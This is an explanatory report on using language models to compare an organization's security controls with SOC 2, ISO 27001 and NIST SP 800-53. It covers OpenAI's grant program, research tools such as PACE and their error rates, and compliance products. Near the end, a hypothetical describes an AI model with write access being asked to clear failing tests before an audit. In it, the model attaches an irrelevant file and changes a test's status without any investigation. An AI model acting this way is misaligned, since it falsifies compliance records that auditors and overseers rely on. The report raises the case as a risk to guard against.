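# Using AI to check an organization's security controls against compliance frameworks

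## What a compliance check involves, and what OpenAI asked for

A company that stores or processes other people's data has to convince those people that it protects the data. Customers ask for proof before they sign a contract, and regulators ask for it in fields such as banking and health care. Companies usually provide it through a compliance check, in which someone compares the company's safeguards with a published set of security requirements and notes where they fall short. Most of the work is reading policies, settings, tickets and logs against the text of the requirements. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, read quickly and cheaply, so using them for this work is an obvious idea. How well they do it depends a good deal on which part of the check they are given.

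In this report, a control is a safeguard that an organization says it operates. A framework is a published set of security requirements for judging those controls. Evidence means the documents, records, settings and logs that show whether a control exists and works. A gap is a requirement, or part of one, that the organization's controls do not meet.

Suppose a company sells software to other businesses. One of its controls requires managers to review their staff's access rights every quarter and the IT team to disable an employee's account within one day of their leaving. The reviews are needed because people who change jobs inside a company tend to keep their old permissions. Disabling the account stops the former employee, or anyone who has stolen their password, from logging in.

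### The frameworks as targets for a machine

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). To get a SOC 2 report, a company hires an independent accounting firm to give a signed opinion, called an attestation, on the company's controls. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes it as the report that customers ask most cloud-software companies and data centers for during a sale. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type II report covers their design and operation over a period, typically six or 12 months according to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*. Customers who ask for "a SOC 2" generally mean Type II.

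The report is based on the Trust Services Criteria, which are general requirements. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), written for the compliance-software vendor Secureframe, counts 61 criteria in five categories. Every report must include the security category, which contains 33 of them. The AICPA's document does not define specific controls (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The company designs its own, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria.

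That makes SOC 2 compliance hard for a program to check, because there is no model answer to match. The invented company chose "every quarter" and "one day" itself. Another company might review its ten most sensitive systems every month and the rest once a year, and an auditor could reasonably accept that too. The AICPA attaches "points of focus" to each criterion as guidance for auditors. They resemble a checklist, but a tool that treated each one as compulsory would report gaps that don't exist.

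ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its security. A certification body audits the system and issues a certificate. PECB, a training and certification company, says an organization must meet clauses 4 to 10 to be certified. Annex A is a reference list of 93 controls, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* sorts into organizational, people, physical and technical themes. An organization decides which of these controls apply to it and justifies each inclusion or exclusion in a Statement of Applicability. It can also add controls from other sources, according to the certification body DQS.

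The Annex A controls are short. Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* gives the whole of A.5.3 as "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." A program has to interpret that for a company of 12 people, where everyone has conflicting duties. It also has to read the Statement of Applicability before it reports any control as missing. A company that develops no software in-house may leave out a control on secure coding, and if its reason is sound, the missing control is not a gap.

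NIST SP 800-53, a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is by far the most detailed of the three. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, contains 1,014 active controls and control enhancements, which are additions that strengthen a basic control. They fall into 20 families, ranging in size from planning, with 11 entries, to system and communications protection, with 139. The reference also shows which entries belong to FedRAMP's baselines, the sets of controls that apply to a given class of system. An organization outside such a program selects its own controls. NIST advises it to assess its risks first and then look in the catalog for specific safeguards.

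Of the three, this is the friendliest to software. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) comes with a machine-readable edition, so a program can load each requirement as a separate item with its own identifier. The wording is specific as well, though with blanks in it. Control AC-2, on account management, is the one closest to the invented company's. In the copy that Open Security Architecture hosts, an organization must review its accounts at an "organization-defined frequency", and it sets its own time limits for acting when people leave or transfer. An enhancement, AC-2(3), deals with disabling accounts, again within a period that the organization chooses. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* (2022) reproduces the four cases it covers:

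- the account has expired;
- the account no longer belongs to anyone;
- the account violates the organization's policy;
- nobody has used the account for a set time.

The company's "every quarter" fills the blank in AC-2, and its "within one day" fills one in AC-2(3). But the one-day rule covers only one of the four cases in AC-2(3), the accounts of people who leave, and the company has written nothing about the other three. A careful comparison would report a partial gap. It would be easy to report a match by mistake, because both texts mention disabling accounts within a time limit.

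Many companies follow more than one framework and want a single control to count for all of them. They use a mapping, a record of which requirements in one framework correspond to those in another. NIST publishes one between its catalog and ISO 27001, but warns, "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables", and says this kind of analysis can be subjective. So even a mapping that experts wrote by hand is an unreliable answer key for testing an AI.

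The frameworks also change. The 2022 edition of ISO 27001 merged 56 older controls into 24, by ANSI's count. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would cut the SOC 2 criteria from 61 to 50 and move access controls from the CC6 series to CC5. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027. Fitzgerald expects companies to redo their mappings, and the AICPA has not issued an official table matching the old criteria to the new ones. A language model that learned the 2017 numbering from its training text may well keep using it.

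### Three questions about one control

Under any framework, a single control raises three questions: whether the written policies cover the requirement, whether the control is in place, and whether it worked as described throughout the period. The first is usually called documented coverage, and the third operating effectiveness. Answering each question for the invented company would require different material.

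| | Managers review access rights every quarter | IT disables a leaver's account within one day |
|---|---|---|
| Do the policies cover it? | A policy that names the reviewers, the systems and the quarterly schedule | A policy that states the one-day limit and when the day starts |
| Is it in place? | A scheduled review with a named reviewer for each system, and the latest completed one | A working procedure by which HR tells IT about departures, and no leaver among today's active accounts |
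| Did it work all year? | Four dated review records, with the changes of access that followed | Every departure in the year, matched with the time at which IT disabled the account |

The answers can differ for the same control. Suppose that 40 people left the company last year. IT disabled 39 accounts within a day and overlooked one, a contractor's, for three weeks in March. The policy is faultless. Someone who inspects the system on December 31 will find no leaver with a live account, because IT closed the last one in the spring. The failure turns up only when someone matches all 40 departures against the log, and only if the list has all 40 on it. If HR does not keep records of contractors, the list will have 39 names and the control will look perfect. (Checking that such a list is complete is part of the auditor's work.)

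Conversely, an IT team may close every account within the hour without ever having written the rule down. The company is then safer than its documents suggest, but a tool that reads only documents will report a gap.

Answering these questions also requires different kinds of access. A program can assess documented coverage from a folder of files. To check whether a control is in place, it needs access to live systems or recent exports from them. To assess operating effectiveness, it needs records of how the control worked over time, which the company must have kept. Of the two types of SOC 2 report, only Type II covers operating effectiveness, which is much of the reason customers prefer it.

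### OpenAI's list and the grants that followed

OpenAI suggested that AI might do this comparison in June 2023, when it launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program to support AI tools for people who defend computer systems. Most of the 16 project ideas in the announcement were familiar security tasks, such as patching software, sorting incident reports and finding flaws in source code. The eleventh was "Analyze an organization's security controls and compare to compliance regimes".

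That is the entire item. OpenAI named no framework, suggested no method and gave no measure of success, although one of the program's stated aims was to quantify what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The wording also doesn't specify which question about a control the analysis should answer. A tool that compares policy documents with ISO 27001 would satisfy a narrow reading, but to satisfy a broad one it would need the company's live systems and a year of its logs.

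OpenAI set aside $1 million for grants, offered in increments of $10,000 as cash, credits for using its models, or something equivalent, so it could make at most a hundred grants. It preferred practical tools and methods and ruled out work on attacking systems. Applicants were to intend their results for "maximal public benefit and sharing". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) let them keep their intellectual property, limited spending to the approved project, and barred confidential material from proposals. Public release is harder for this idea than for most of the others on the list. Companies seldom publish their internal policies, access lists or audit evidence, so a team would have had to find a willing company or make up the data.

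A year later, the program had received over 600 applications, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). The paper describes eight of the funded projects. Three were about securing AI itself: defenses against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, protection for private training data, and secure hardware for running models. Others dealt with vulnerabilities in code, automated responses to intruders, automated attack exercises, and training for journalists and investigators. None of the eight compared an organization's controls with a framework.

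CoGuard, a Canadian startup, came closest. It looks for software misconfigurations, which are missing or wrong settings that may let an outsider reach sensitive data. Such tools check settings against rules, which go out of date as the software changes. CoGuard used its grant to study whether OpenAI's models could identify and add new rules while maintaining or improving the existing ones. In BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, co-founder Albert Heinle said the idea "turned out to be successful". He would not disclose the size of the grant, and BetaKit reported no error rate or other result that would let readers judge the success.

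The research only partly overlaps with the item on OpenAI's list. Frameworks contain requirements about settings, and a configuration test can provide evidence that a control is in place. But the research covered writing and maintaining those tests, not deciding whether a company meets SOC 2. A settings test can't show, for example, that a manager actually looked at the access list in the second quarter.

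OpenAI has not publicly named a grant for the comparison since then either. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects by March 2025, but it does not list them, so one of the unnamed projects may have taken up the idea. The priorities OpenAI announced at the same time were software patching, model privacy, detection of and response to attackers, integration with security tools, and the security of AI agents, but not compliance.

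In 2026 the program turned toward larger grants for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of doing that in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the initial recipients. The first two work on the security of software components, and the other two on vulnerability research. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized model access, training and support for organizations such as water utilities and local governments. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* requires applicants to explain how they would use Daybreak credits to "find, prioritize, and fix security vulnerabilities".

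OpenAI still invites smaller research proposals through the original program's form, the *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*. It asks for cases where current models fall short in security work, with supporting data, and keeps the 2023 conditions on defensive use and public benefit. A team could apply on those terms to measure how well models compare controls with a framework, though this would fall outside the priorities OpenAI has announced since 2025.

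## Comparing written policies with a framework's requirements

Researchers outside OpenAI have since measured how well language models compare controls with a framework. Most of this work examines whether an organization's written policies cover the framework's requirements. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) reports one of the more thorough tests, of a tool called PACE (Policy Assessment with Control Evidence).

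PACE reads an organization's security policies and gives each control in NIST SP 800-53 one of three labels:

- "fully covered" if the policies address the control's aim and give the main details;
- "partially covered" if they contain something relevant but leave an important element out or unclear;
- "not covered" if they contain nothing meaningful on it.

The labels describe the documents only.

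### From a folder of policies to a list of gaps

Suppose the invented company's access policy contains the sentence "Access rights on all systems are subject to quarterly review" but never names a reviewer.

PACE first converts the policies to plain text and splits them into passages of 512 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), or a little under 400 English words. Neighboring passages share 50 tokens, which makes a cut less likely to separate related statements. PACE stores each passage with the name of its document and section.

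The next step is retrieval, which means selecting the passages most relevant to a question and giving them to the model along with the question. PACE selects passages using an embedding model, a small program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compares the control's numbers with those of every passage and picks the closest passages. The sentence about quarterly review should rank near the top for NIST's account management control, even though the company writes "access rights" where NIST writes "accounts".

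A language model then compares all the retrieved passages with the control's text and chooses a label. In this example, the passages address the right subject and state a frequency but don't name a reviewer, so the label should be "partially covered".

PACE looks for gaps only after it has assigned a label other than "fully covered", as it did here. It should report that nobody is responsible for the review and recommend that the policy assign it to a role. It keeps the control, passages, label, gap and recommendation in one record so a person can check the reasoning against the original documents.

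In this example, the company may have a separate document on staff duties that makes managers responsible for access reviews. If PACE doesn't retrieve the relevant passage, it will report a gap that doesn't exist.

### How often PACE was right

Saha and Shukla tested PACE on 1,007 NIST controls and the real, anonymized policies of two organizations, about 80,000 words each. Two security researchers, with seven and four years' experience, independently labeled every control for both organizations and then settled their differences. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76 for the first organization and 0.71 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed mostly over whether coverage was full or partial. These cases are also the hardest for PACE, and the labels used to score it on them are negotiated opinions.

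The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Suppose the experts label 110 controls "fully covered", and a tool gives 100 controls that label, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its own "fully covered" labels that are correct, is 80%. Its recall, the share of the experts' 110 that it found, is 73%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 76% here. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. A tool that labeled all 1,007 controls "fully covered" would have 100% recall but only 11% precision, giving an F1 of 20%. With three labels, researchers usually calculate an F1 for each and average them.

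Saha and Shukla compared PACE with five simpler set-ups, all using the same language model.

| Set-up | F1, first organization | F1, second organization |
|---|---|---|
| Policies given to the model without retrieval | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieval of whole documents | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Retrieval of passages by keyword | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Retrieval of passages by meaning, with label and gaps in one step | 64.9% | 65.4% |
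| Retrieval by meaning plus a second ranking, in one step | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| PACE: retrieval by meaning, then the label, then any gaps | 88.5% | 82.3% |

Without retrieval, the model's accuracy for the first organization was 54.6%, little better than the 47.3% it would have scored by marking every control "not covered". Retrieving passages by meaning added 14 to 17 points of F1, and labeling controls in a separate step from the search for gaps added another 17 to 24. Saha and Shukla think the separation helps because a model doing everything at once may find a passage on the right subject and treat the control as fully covered.

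In a sample of 200 controls per organization, the top-ranked retrieved passage was relevant in only about 70% of cases and was enough on its own to support a label in about two-thirds. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers rated the gaps PACE identified 4.3 and 4.1 for correctness at the two organizations, but its recommendations only 3.7 and 3.5 for usefulness. Recommending a fix is harder than finding a gap because it can require knowledge of the company, such as who should do a review when the policy names no reviewer.

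PACE's best accuracy was 90.67% for the first organization and 84.91% for the second, or about 94 and 152 wrong labels out of 1,007 controls. For the stronger models, most errors were one step off, such as labeling a control "fully covered" when the experts had called it partially covered.

That error is more serious than the reverse. When PACE labels a fully covered control as partial, somebody spends a few minutes rereading the policy and finds the detail. But when it labels a partially covered control as full, it never searches for gaps, and nobody has a reason to look again. The invented company would go into its audit believing that its access reviews were properly documented. Saha and Shukla call this false assurance, and point out that neither accuracy nor F1 measures how often it happens.

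Running the tool on all 1,007 controls took about four hours and cost $84.60 in model fees. Saha and Shukla did not measure how much reviewer time it saves.

### Tests of newer models

PACE's best scores came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The tests of newer models use different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how much PACE would gain from an upgrade.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the privacy policies of ten popular apps against the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The models outperformed older specialized tools. These policies average about 5,300 words, so a model can read each one whole, which is much easier than finding one sentence among 80,000 words.

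*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, used retrieval on the frameworks instead of the policies to find the requirement that applies to each of 93 security risks. Retrieval raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the ISO 27001 controls from 43.0% to 79.6% but made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.6, which already scored 86.0%. On the EU's 2025 guidance for its NIS2 cybersecurity directive, retrieval raised both models' accuracy from 0% to about a third.

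The same models also judged coverage, and they were too strict. An information security expert had prepared the 93 risks so that 31 were fully covered, 31 partially and 31 not at all. GPT-5.1 with retrieval matched the expert on 61 of them and never answered "covered". Mariyanayagam also reports a "relaxed" accuracy, which counts a neighboring label as correct, of 98.9% for this set-up. That figure means very little, because a program that always answered "partially covered" would score 100%.

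Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, got much worse results on IT-Grundschutz, the German government's detailed security standard. They used the documents of RecPlast, a fictitious manufacturer for which the German authorities have published a complete set of answers. The models had to decide whether RecPlast met each of 3,497 requirements. GPT-4.1 did best, with an accuracy of 32%, although answering "yes" to everything would have scored 82%.

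Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could not tell a document that mentions a safeguard from one that proves the company has it. Their question may be part of the problem, because they asked whether RecPlast had implemented each requirement, and a careful human with only the documents might often have answered "not shown" too.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven of the most recent models a harder test, in financial auditing. The models had to complete auditors' worksheets using the files of invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. The best model passed 69.17% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 44.44% on all eight attempts. Consistency matters for compliance as well, since rerunning a check on unchanged policies should find the same gaps.

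### Hallucination, and scores that hide it

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that its source material does not support. In a policy comparison, the model can report a safeguard that the company never wrote down.

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models that run on an ordinary processor, because some companies can't afford expensive hardware or don't want to send their policies to a cloud service. The models judged three real sets of policies against the 93 controls in ISO 27002, the companion standard that explains the controls in ISO 27001's Annex A. Certified auditors had already marked each control as conforming or non-conforming.

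Every prompt contained both the text of the ISO requirement and passages from the company's policies, and many of the models mistook the requirement for the policy. Gemma 3n, for example, answered that a policy mentioned data masking, which means hiding the real values in sensitive data, when only the requirement did. Negi and colleagues blame both the design of the prompt and the weakness of the models.

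The confidence scores did not help find such errors. "Non-conforming" verdicts came with a score of 30 and "conforming" ones with 90 or 95, whether or not the verdict was correct. Gemma 3 gave a score of 65 twice, once for a correct verdict and once for an incorrect one. If a company used scores like these to send only low-confidence verdicts to a human, the reviewer would see the reported gaps but miss safeguards the AI had invented.

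Accuracy can mislead in this test too, because the policy sets are so lopsided. In Set A, the auditors found 21 controls conforming and 72 non-conforming. A program that always answers "non-conforming" is right 72 times out of 93, an accuracy of 77%, without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the program and the auditor would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. This program always answers "non-conforming" and the auditor does so 77% of the time, so actual agreement and chance agreement are both 77%. Kappa is zero because its numerator is the difference between the two.

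A program that gets 15 of the 21 conforming controls and 60 of the other 72 right has an accuracy of 81%, which looks hardly better. But it labels 27 controls "conforming" and 66 "non-conforming", so chance agreement is (27 × 21 + 66 × 72) ÷ 93², or 61%, and kappa is 0.50.

The best model in the ReCon test, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.53. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on conforming and non-conforming controls, was 75%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Four of the eight models had a kappa below 0.2. The two researchers in the PACE test had much higher agreement with each other, but they were choosing among three labels, so the results are only roughly comparable.

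Larger models also invent details. When Muth and Margraf had models list which of RecPlast's systems depend on which, the models often added connections that the documents didn't support but that are common in companies, such as a web server using a certain kind of database. A reviewer who knows the field could easily miss these errors because they would expect to find such connections.

A model can also reach a correct verdict without using the requirement. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted or altered the rule. Deleting it changed only 5.3% of the verdicts, replacing it with a rule from another area changed 8.2%, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models scored about as well without the rule as with it.

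One reason is that the facts in many of the cases made the answer obvious. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. But the experiment is worth repeating on any compliance tool, because a model that assesses policies against general security principles will miss changes to a framework.

### Mapping one framework to another

Companies that follow several frameworks also use language models to write mappings, and the planned change to the SOC 2 criteria will give them more mappings to write. The results are hard to judge when there is no official mapping to compare them with. Voicu (2026) proposes five tests for that situation in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance.

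Voicu tried them on 20 controls from the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The model had to map each control to FAIR-CAM, which sorts controls by how they affect risk, such as by preventing a loss, correcting other controls or supporting decisions. This takes some understanding of what each control does. For example, a control that requires a policy on the security of AI training systems belongs under supporting decisions, because it sets expectations rather than stopping an attack itself.

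| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model agree with a human expert? | Kappa of 0.85 |
| Does it use only categories that exist, in valid combinations? | No violations of 82 rules |
| Does it agree with a mapping derived from published ones? | 7 of 11 controls |
| Can it tell apart two controls with similar wording but different functions? | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Does it give the same answer when the control is reworded? | 79% of cases |

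The model often couldn't distinguish a control that assesses a threat from one that resists it, because both descriptions use much the same words. This weakness appears in the fourth result but not in the first two, which would satisfy most people. Rewording a control without changing its meaning altered about a fifth of the labels, although the model responded correctly whenever a change in wording should have changed the answer.

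Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.92 for agreement among four raters. Three were runs of the same model, so the figure partly measures how consistent the model was between runs.

The test used only 20 controls and one human expert. With eight pairs, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, so the test shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

### Which checks catch which errors

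Requiring a tool to quote the passage behind each label, with its location, lets reviewers catch invented policy text. A plain text search of the company's files would have exposed the data masking error in seconds. Checking quotes won't reveal a passage that retrieval missed, or show that a genuine passage covers less of the requirement than its label indicates.

An ordinary program can use fixed rules to reject answers that would be wrong whatever the policies contain, such as a control number that doesn't exist, a category from an old edition of a framework, or a gap attached to a control labeled "fully covered". These rules can't detect a wrong answer that uses valid control numbers and categories and doesn't contradict itself. In Voicu's test, all the mappings passed the rules, including the four that disagreed with the published route.

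Finding errors of judgment, such as labeling partial coverage as full, requires an expert. Voicu suggests having one independently classify 20 to 30 controls chosen to cover every category. At the error rate PACE had for the first organization, a random sample of 30 would contain about three wrong labels. Checking that sample would give a rough idea of the tool's reliability, but about 90 errors would remain among the unchecked controls.

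The expert's time may be better spent on controls labeled fully covered, because errors there do the most harm by giving false assurance. In the PACE test, only 110 controls at one organization and 130 at the other were fully covered. If a tool uses that label about as often, the expert can check every control with that label by reviewing only about an eighth of the framework.

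## Checking live systems and collecting evidence

A policy may require IT to disable a leaver's account within a day, but the only evidence of whether IT did so is in the company's systems. Products such as Vanta, Drata and Secureframe connect to those systems to collect it.

### From a setting to a framework

A connector is software that copies settings and records from another system into the compliance product. The invented company would need at least two connectors, one for its identity provider, which manages staff logins, and one for its HR system, which holds the departure dates.

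According to Vanta's developer documentation, a test checks every record of one type, such as user accounts, against a rule, such as "multi-factor authentication is on". Each record passes or fails, and by default the whole test fails if any record does. Vanta links the result to every control that the test supports, and through those controls to the frameworks. It reruns the test as new data arrives.

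A single test of the accounts of people who have left can count toward SOC 2's access criteria, ISO 27001's control on access rights and NIST's AC-2(3). This saves a lot of repeated work, but it also repeats any mistake across all three frameworks. The company's one-day rule covers only one of the four cases in AC-2(3), so marking that control as passed would overstate what the test established.

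Vanta supplies built-in tests and lets customers write their own. Custom tests can combine two types of record. Checking that former employees' accounts have been closed requires this, because the test has to match names on the HR list with accounts in the identity provider. Customers can also relax a rule so that the test passes if at least one record does. That would be a bad choice for this check, since the test would pass even if 11 of 12 former employees' accounts were still open.

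These tests are fixed, so the same data always produces the same answer, but a pass can rest on very little evidence. Some of Vanta's tests pass by default because the service has the security feature built in and customers can't turn it off. If Vanta can't query the service, it relies on the service's own security documentation. One of Drata's tests is for a control that requires companies to use a checklist when people leave. The test fails if the company's policies contain no checklist, so a pass shows that the checklist exists but not that anyone followed it.

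### Twelve leavers

Suppose 12 people leave the invented company in one quarter of the following year. IT disables 11 of their accounts within a day and the twelfth after nine days.

Drata's *Test 95* is close to the test this company needs. It supports a control that requires a company to remove former employees' access within one business day, and it fails if any of them can still get into the company's cloud infrastructure. A test that applied the same rule to the invented company's accounts would fail and identify the owner of the open twelfth account. It would pass again once IT closed that account.

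To assess the whole quarter, the company needs historical records. Drata keeps a record of when access ended, even if IT deletes the account. For some tests, Vanta's *Automated test history* shows how long each failing item stayed unresolved. From such records, the company can calculate that it met its limit for 11 of 12 leavers, or 92%, and missed it by eight days for the other.

Cases close to the company's 24-hour limit require more precise data, because changes can take up to 24 hours to appear in Drata. To tell whether IT closed an account after 20 hours or 28, someone may have to check the original system's log.

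### Correct answers about incomplete data

Now suppose the twelfth account is in a second identity system, which the company inherited when it bought a smaller business. Nobody has connected that system to the compliance product.

| | Both systems connected | Second system missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers on the HR list | 12 | 12 |
| Leavers' accounts in the data | 12 | 11 |
| Accounts closed within a day | 11 | 11 |
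| Result for the quarter | 11 of 12: fail | 11 of 11: pass |

The second result is correct for 11 accounts, but it misleads because the company will present it as covering all its leavers. The test would pass every day even if IT had never closed the twelfth account. Running it more often wouldn't help, and neither would a better AI model working from the same data.

In this case, comparing the totals would reveal the problem, because there are 12 leavers and only 11 accounts. But if the twelfth leaver also had an account in the main system and IT closed it promptly, both totals would be 12. The company would then need a list of all its login systems from another source, such as its purchasing records, to find the missing account.

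Missing HR data can hide leavers too. When a customer has connected only an identity provider, Drata imports nearly everyone in it as a current employee. A leaver whose account IT forgot to close then looks like a member of staff, which is exactly the mistake the test is supposed to catch. Customers can also narrow the data by their own choices. Drata lets them import only selected groups of users, and Vanta ignores staff data that a customer marks as out of scope, according to DeLange in *How Does a Person's Employment Status get Determined?*

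Some accounts are not managed by the identity provider. Valence Security's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026) notes that GitHub, NetSuite and Salesforce often allow separate local logins, which can keep working after IT disables the main account. The problem is real, though Valence has a commercial interest in it because it sells security software for such services.

When Vanta can't monitor an account, it asks an administrator to confirm that the account is closed. Hodo's *Offboarding Personnel* explains that administrators can tick off these accounts one by one or click "Mark all deactivated". They can also override the status of a monitored account if they give a reason. Vanta logs these actions with timestamps, and Hodo suggests showing this record to auditors. For an unmonitored account, though, the timestamp records when an administrator marked it closed, which could be days after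 it closed or while it was still open.

Muth and Margraf describe the same danger in IT-Grundschutz, where an organization lists its systems early on, after defining the scope. A server missing from that list is left out of the whole security plan, and staff may never patch or monitor it.

### What the language models do

Vendors use language models for work that is hard to reduce to a fixed rule. A model can read a screenshot or a signed document and judge whether it supports a control. It can also draft policies, suggest mappings or propose fixes. Its answers may vary from one run to the next, and it can hallucinate, as in policy review.

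A model can also help write a fixed test, much as CoGuard tried to do with configuration rules. This is safer because a person can inspect the test before anyone relies on it, and the model is not used in the daily checks.

Strike Graph, another compliance vendor, has a feature called Verify AI that checks whether evidence is accurate and complete enough for a control, according to TechIntelPro's *Strike Graph Enhances AI Platform for Enterprise Compliance with New AI Features*. Strike Graph's AI Security Assistant helps customers set up connectors and, the company says, writes the code. In August 2026 the company added Atlas, which monitors a customer's compliance and proposes fixes. Users must approve a plan before Atlas acts on it, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Strike Graph launches Atlas AI adviser for compliance*.

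AI-written connectors need particular care because a mistake in one can affect every test that uses its data. Suppose a connector fetches only the first 100 of a system's 130 accounts. It produces no error message, and the tests run normally on those 100. Comparing the number of accounts fetched with the number in the system would catch this.

### When an assistant can change the record

In August 2026, Secureframe launched a hosted server that connects AI assistants such as Claude to a customer's compliance records, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Secureframe launches hosted AI server for compliance*. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A user can type "show me failing SOC 2 controls" and get an answer from their company's current data.

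The assistant can also make changes. Secureframe's catalog lists 112 operations and labels 49 of them "write", including updating a test, attaching evidence to it and archiving a connection to another system. An earlier version, which customers hosted themselves, was read-only, according to Glama's *Secureframe MCP Server*. Strike Graph's *Security Assistant MCP Server* is still read-only.

A read-only assistant that misreads a record gives the user a wrong answer but leaves the record unchanged. An assistant with write access can put its mistake into the record, where colleagues and auditors may take it as fact.

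Suppose the invented company's leaver test is failing and a manager asks the assistant to "clear the failing tests before the audit". The assistant could add a comment asking IT to explain the nine-day delay. Or it could attach an irrelevant file and change the test's status, which would make the dashboard look better without anyone having investigated the delay.

Secureframe's *Now Available* warns customers that an assistant can "change real data" and advises them to review its actions before confirming them. The assistant has the same permissions as the user who connects it. Price, in *Secureframe MCP Server*, says there is no read-only mode, but customers can connect the assistant through a user account with a restricted role. A separate account would also make the assistant's changes easier to trace, because if it uses a manager's account, a log that records only the account name can't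 show whether the manager or the assistant made a change.

Price says the server does not yet provide the content of a customer's general policies. The assistant can find a failing leaver test, but it can't check the result against the policy's one-day limit unless someone supplies the policy text.

### Time saved and measured accuracy

Nobody outside the vendors appears to have published a test of how accurately Vanta, Drata, Secureframe or Strike Graph reviews evidence. The vendors' own figures tend to be about time and money. For example, Vanta says in its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace that it raises compliance teams' productivity by an average of 129% and that customers report a 526% return over three years. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a product can save time even if it reviews evidence poorly.

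*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested popular models on four kinds of investigation task, using system logs from 51 scenarios, some containing attacks and some harmless. Results were mixed, but converting the logs to a more compact form first improved some models' performance on every task. Compliance tools also have to find a few relevant events in long logs, so preparing the data may help them too. However, the study did not test whether models could judge if a control had worked.

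*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne et al., 2026) describes AI agents that try to bring an operating system into line with the US Defense Department's security configuration rules. The agents propose a fix, receive feedback and try again, whereas older tools apply fixes that somebody wrote in advance. Hamara and colleagues found that success depended less on the size of the model than on how well it used tools and gathered information, which is encouraging for companies that want to run a small model on their own computers. But repairing a setting now doesn't provide evidence of what it was months earlier.

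### OSCAL

Much of what a model has to work out from documents could instead be stored as structured data. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a machine-readable format for this. An OSCAL catalog contains a framework's requirements, and a system security plan describes a particular system and records which controls are in place. Other files hold the assessment plan and results, linked to the relevant controls.

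*Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) notes that OSCAL catalogs split a control's text into separate statements. That would help with AC-2(3), because a program could record a separate result for each of its four cases. OSCAL also gives each blank in a control its own identifier, so the company can store "one day" as the value for the right blank. A model then doesn't have to find the limit in a policy and infer which requirement it belongs to.

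OSCAL's assessment files describe tasks in language meant for people, so someone still has to turn an instruction to examine account records into a query a computer can run. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that avoids this step for one kind of system. While a developer trains an AI model, the tool runs programmed checks and writes the results directly to an OSCAL file.

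Language models can also produce OSCAL files from ordinary documents. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) tested a system that does this on an invented water utility. Scanning a real utility's control equipment can disrupt it, so the system relied on a written description and a report of which devices were visible from the internet. A language model first extracted a list of equipment and software. The system then used fixed queries to look up known vulnerabilities in official databases, and produced a security plan and an assessment report in OSCAL.

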